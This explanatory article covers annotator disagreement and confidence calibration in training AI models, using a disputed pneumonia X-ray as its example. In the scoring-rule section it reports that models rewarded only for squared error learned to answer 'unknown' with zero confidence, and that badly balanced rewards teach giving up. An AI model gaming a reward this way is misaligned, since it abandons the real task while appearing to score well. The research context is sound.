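The annotators' role affects whom developers should hire and how they should treat disagreement. If annotators extend the developers' own judgment, developers need people who think as they do, and can test annotators' answers against their own. If annotators provide evidence about a fact, developers need experts. If annotators have the authority to decide the label, developers need a random or representative group, and removing people who disagree would defeat the purpose.

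Coyne gives InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project, as an example of mixed roles. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured raters who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. But they told raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater couldn't tell from this instruction whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own judgement.

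Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own raters, instructions and way of combining answers. For an X-ray report, the designers could decide on the tone and radiologists could judge the accuracy. This costs more than a single overall rating, and the developers still have to decide how much each dimension counts in the final reward.

Evidence should settle a dispute about what an X-ray shows. Six radiologists can all see a consolidation and be wrong, and one good CT scan can outweigh all six. Designers may also overrule the radiologists, but only with better evidence. Coyne suggests that agreement is a reasonable check on factual labels and that a majority answer may be enough, citing Condorcet's argument about voting. This gives agreement too much weight for faint findings, which most readers may miss.

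### Is an enlarged heart a fact?

Some labels mix fact and convention. A common rule calls a heart enlarged if it is more than half as wide as the chest. Suppose a film shows a heart 15.2 cm wide in a chest 30 cm wide, a ratio of about 0.51. The label "enlarged heart" then combines the answers to three questions:

1. How wide are the heart and the chest on the film? This is a fact, and readers who disagree can measure again.
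2. Where is the cut-off? This is a convention. The designers can choose one, or they can find out which one radiologists use.
3. Should the report mention a heart that is barely over the line? This depends on how much harm a miss or a false alarm would do, so patients and their doctors may have a better claim to decide than either the designers or the readers.

Coyne makes a similar distinction about politics. Who won the 2020 US election is a fact, but he would let representative raters decide whether a model should state the answer or decline.

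Two readers can agree that the ratio is 0.51 and still give opposite labels because they use different cut-offs. If developers store the ratio instead of the label, they can change the cut-off later without asking anyone to read the film again. Even an exact ratio is limited evidence, because a heart looks wider on film when the patient hasn't taken a full breath.

### Physicians who grade chatbots

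Separating the questions should reduce disagreement if unclear questions cause much of it. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) looked for the causes of disagreement in medical judgements. HealthBench is a test in which a language model grades chatbots' answers to health questions against written criteria. To check this grading, 186 physicians judged whether answers met some of the criteria. They made 60,896 yes-or-no judgements on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Since 77% of their judgements were positive, this corresponds to a kappa of a little under 0.4.

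The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variance in the labels and the individual physician for only 2.4%, which means few physicians were generally strict or lenient. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to case-by-case variation in the physicians' judgement. But some of it must come from real differences between good and bad answers, because their statistical model has no separate term for the case. Judging by the disagreement rate, differences that the physicians agreed on make up roughly a quarter of the 81.8%.

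In a separate process, physicians had tagged some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they contained. The tags cover 8,526 cases.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Disagreement | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

This suggests that developers could prevent some disagreement by supplying the missing information, but it's unclear how much, because the tags explain only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Of the cases, 94.1% had exactly two graders, so most disputes are one against one, and we can't tell from them how a larger group would split. No physician graded the same case twice, so some disagreements could be lapses.

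The comparison isn't an experiment either. Questions with missing context probably lead to criteria about whether the chatbot should have asked for more information, and physicians disagreed most about such criteria (30.0%). Adding the context might simply make those criteria irrelevant.

HealthBench's physicians judged answers, and two physicians who favour different diagnoses can both approve of an answer that admits doubt, so the figure of 1.01 doesn't mean that doctors agree about ambiguous X-rays. Radiologists who disagree about "pneumonia" might likewise agree that "possible pneumonia" is a good report.

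### Psychiatrists with different outlooks

Individual raters mattered much more in a study of mental health. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages expressing distress. After practising together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists rated the responses on eight five-point scales, such as empathy and likelihood of harm. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295.

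The psychiatrists agreed least on whether a response made the AI's limits clear. One gave 92% of the responses a 2 out of 5, explaining in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Their average scores on this scale differed by 1.69 points.

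In interviews, one psychiatrist put avoiding harm first, another wanted responses that would keep people engaged until they sought help, and the third stressed the user's cultural background. Disagreement was high for responses about suicide and self-harm, and lowest for those about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication could settle such disputes, because an expert would have to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. Averaging doesn't help either, since it produces a score that matches nobody's standard. They suggest asking experts to state their philosophy before they start rating, and keeping the ratings separate by philosophy.

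Part of the dispute looks easier to settle, because anyone can check whether a response says that it comes from an AI. Coyne recommends asking this separately, which would probably bring near-perfect agreement and leave the psychiatrists to disagree about whether a response must say so. The low correlations may also partly reflect how similar the responses were, and three people can't show how common each outlook is.

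A dispute over an X-ray can involve both facts and priorities. Whether a patch is in the lung is a question of fact, but a radiologist who puts safety first may report a doubtful patch that a colleague would leave out.

### One X-ray, six options

Suppose ten radiologists read the X-ray of a patient with a cough. There is a faint density at the base of the left lung. Asked whether the film shows pneumonia, six say yes and four say no. The developers have six options:

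| Option | Disagreement it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify the question | Definition, threshold and taste | New guidelines, and new readings of old films |
| Add evidence | Detection, and films that don't settle the question | Scans, follow-up and delay |
| Adjudicate | Detection and definition | Specialists' time |
| Keep the distribution | None, but the split stays in the data | Readings from more than one person |
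| Down-weight or drop the film | None, but the film has less influence | Fewer hard cases to learn from |
| Let the model state uncertainty | Whatever the other options leave unsettled | A reward that is harder to design |

The developers could clarify the question by asking separately whether there is an opacity at the base of the left lung and how likely it is that an infection caused it. Readers who all saw an opacity but disagreed about calling it pneumonia would then give the same answer to the first question, but those who overlooked it would overlook it again. Even with clear definitions, readers can still apply different thresholds, as in van Assen and colleagues' study, where all six radiologists agreed on only 18% of the films.

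The HealthBench result also somewhat supports telling readers more about the patient, such as whether there is a fever. But if the model won't receive the same information, it will learn from the labels to give answers that the film alone can't justify.

A CT scan adds evidence, much as a second camera can expose a faked grasp, and it could show that all ten readers were wrong. However, doctors mostly scan the patients they are worried about. Suppose that, among patients with films like this one, 60% of those who get a scan have pneumonia but only 20% of the others do. A model trained only on the scanned patients would then overdiagnose pneumonia in the rest. A scan can also reveal a patch that left no trace on the X-ray, in which case the label would be correct but a model that sees only the X-ray could match it only by guessing.

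Adjudication works well if the four who said no missed the density, but it can't correct an error all ten readers share. If the four saw the density and thought it was a blood vessel, discussion may lead the readers to adopt a new convention or defer to the most confident person. The developers could reduce that risk by allowing "unresolved" as a verdict.

Keeping the distribution means storing the six yes votes and four no votes, or a soft label of 0.6. Collecting ten readings of every film is expensive, so *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) used only two raters. Even so, training a separate detector on each rater's labels and combining the detectors gave more reliable confidence scores than training on mixed labels, with no loss of accuracy.

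Two studies suggest ways to keep the distribution with fewer labels or without retraining. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, adjusting a model's confidence with one annotator's label per image worked about as well as using the full distribution, because single votes, unlike majority labels, reflect the split on average. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), which concerns the severity of cyberbullying, recovered most of the spread of annotators' labels with a small adjustment to a finished model. Both methods still need some labels from individual annotators.

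Developers could use a language model to predict how people would split on a label instead of asking them, but its accuracy may depend on how it was trained. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with verifiable rewards against related models trained with human feedback, using data on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot responses. On the items that divided people most, the models trained with verifiable rewards predicted the split better in only 18% of comparisons. They did so in 62% of comparisons on a random sample, so their weakness seems to be specific to strongly disputed items, where developers would most want a prediction.

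A stored distribution helps only if the later stages of training use it. A reward model that gives each output a single score can't represent that annotators are split into two camps, so some researchers predict a mean and a spread instead. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that predicts a whole distribution of scores, which has several peaks more often when people's ratings are strongly divided. Even then, the 0.6 records opinions and may be far from the probability of pneumonia.

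Dropping disputed films takes the least work, but it changes what the model learns about pneumonia. Suppose 100 of 1,000 films show pneumonia, and readers disagree on 40 of these and on 20 of the 900 healthy ones. Dropping every disputed film removes 40% of the pneumonia films and about 2% of the healthy ones, so the share with pneumonia falls from 10% to 6.4%. The remaining pneumonia cases are also the obvious ones. Down-weighting disputed films loses less information, but a film with a wrong majority label still pushes the model towards the wrong answer, only more weakly.

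### Scoring a stated probability

The last option changes the kind of answer that the model gives. The model states a probability q that the finding is present, and the developers score it once they have an answer to compare it with. With a squared-error score, also known as the Brier score, the cost is (1 − q)² if the finding is present and q² if it is absent. Suppose it is present in 60% of films like this one. The average cost is then:

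0.6 × (1 − q)² + 0.4 × q²

| Stated probability | Average cost |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.40 |

If the true probability is p and the model states q, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The model can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p, so stating the true probability gives the lowest average penalty. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Some reasonable-looking rules lack it. If the penalty were the absolute difference between q and the outcome, and p were 0.6, the average penalty would be 0.48 for stating 0.6 but only 0.40 for stating certainty, so the model would learn to exaggerate.

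A proper score can still fail if the model chooses the answer as well as the confidence. A model could answer "unknown", which the answer key always marks as wrong, state a confidence of 0, and receive no penalty. When Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small Qwen model with the squared-error score alone, its accuracy fell almost to zero on all four question sets they tried (*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*).

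Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this problem by adding a reward for being right:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. In the example, answering "pneumonia" with a confidence of 0.6 scores 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average. Answering "no pneumonia" with a confidence of 0.4 scores 0.16, and a deliberately wrong answer scores 0. In general, an answer with an honest confidence of p scores p² on average, so the model does best by giving the most likely answer and stating its true probability.

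The reward for correctness and the penalty for squared error must be balanced. If the squared error counts double, an honest answer with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p(2p − 1). This is negative whenever p is below 0.5, so the model does better by giving up. Tan and colleagues tested this on questions with some of the necessary text removed. On the hardest ones, accuracy was 21.0% with a reward for correctness alone, 20.3% with the balanced reward and 9.6% when the squared error counted double. The double weight did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another. For X-rays, a badly balanced reward could teach a model to give up on films that readers dispute.

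### Experiments with calibrated confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 60% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.6 are right. To measure calibration error, researchers group answers by stated confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which were missing. With a reward for correctness alone, the model was 63.0% accurate and had a calibration error of 0.37. With the combined reward, it was 62.1% accurate and had a calibration error of 0.03. In a separate mathematics experiment, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. The gains carried over only partly to six other sets of questions, where the model trained on the paragraph questions with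 the combined reward had an average calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the one rewarded only for correctness.

*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment to the disputed X-ray. Its method, ConRad, trains a vision-language model to write a chest X-ray report and rate its confidence from 0 to 10. The reward is a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily than squared error. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) used the same kind of reward for answers to text questions. ConRad's training adjusts only how the model chooses the confidence numbers, which removes the incentive to write a bad report and honestly give it a low rating.

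The model rates the whole report in one version and each sentence in the other. Training reduced the calibration error from 0.642 to 0.106 for reports and from 0.438 to 0.239 for sentences. Reinforcement learning may not be essential, since a small separate network that used the model's internal state reached 0.121 for reports.

The model's confidence was still a weak indicator of whether a given sentence was correct. Of 6,317 sentences, only 53 got the maximum rating of 10, and the hospital's report supported about 64% of those. Keeping only these sentences would have removed nearly all the content, so Bani-Harouni and colleagues recommend marking doubtful sentences for a radiologist to check instead of deleting them. When three raters judged 50 reports, the correlation between the model's confidence and their average rating was 0.27, up from 0.07 before training.

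A model could also list several diagnoses with a confidence for each. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give three possible diagnoses from a description of a patient's symptoms. It scored 0.77 for covering the correct diagnoses, compared with 0.65 for a model trained to give one diagnosis and its confidence, but its first answer was less accurate (0.43 compared with 0.55). That tradeoff may be worthwhile if a doctor will read the whole list, but not if software acts on the first entry.

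Another option is to train a model to copy radiologists' own expressions of doubt. *UR²-MLLM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on phrases such as "may" and "cannot exclude", each linked to a region of the X-ray, and then rewarded it for looking again at a region that matched its description. The model's reports became more similar to the hospital's, but no part of the reward measures whether "may" corresponds to the right probability.

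### Calibrated to the panel

All these scores compare the model's confidence with a reference answer. Tan and colleagues warn that errors in marking answers can carry over into the model's confidence. ConRad's rewards are based on the hospital's report, so if radiologists often miss a certain kind of nodule, the model should learn to give low confidence to a sentence that correctly describes one. This follows from the reward, though Bani-Harouni and colleagues didn't test it.

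Votes from a panel cause the same problem. Suppose the model can't tell a thousand faint films apart, and CT scans would show the finding in 90% of them. Readers report it in 65% of the patients who have it and in 15% of those who don't. The share of yes votes is:

0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.60

The table shows the average squared error when developers score the model against a randomly chosen reader's vote or against the scan.

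| Stated probability | Cost against a reader's vote | Cost against the CT scan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

Training on votes therefore pushes the model to predict 0.6, although the correct probability is 0.9. The model would be perfectly calibrated to the panel, because 60% of the votes are yes when it predicts 0.6, but it would badly understate how many patients have the finding.

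*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives the general rule for readers whose error rates are the same at every level of model confidence:

expected vote = a + (b − a) × true probability

Here a is the readers' false-alarm rate and b is their sensitivity. More films or more readers would make the estimate of 0.60 more precise without moving it toward 0.90. A majority vote could move the label closer to the truth, but only for findings that readers usually catch. The majority label for the film with six yes votes and four no votes is a definite yes, so a model that gave yes a probability of 1 would receive no penalty.

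If developers had CT scans for a sample of the patients, they could estimate a and b and reverse the calculation: (0.60 − 0.15) / (0.65 − 0.15) = 0.90. Readers miss faint densities more often than obvious ones, so to get the right error rates for the disputed film, the developers would need scans from patients whose X-rays were about as hard to read.
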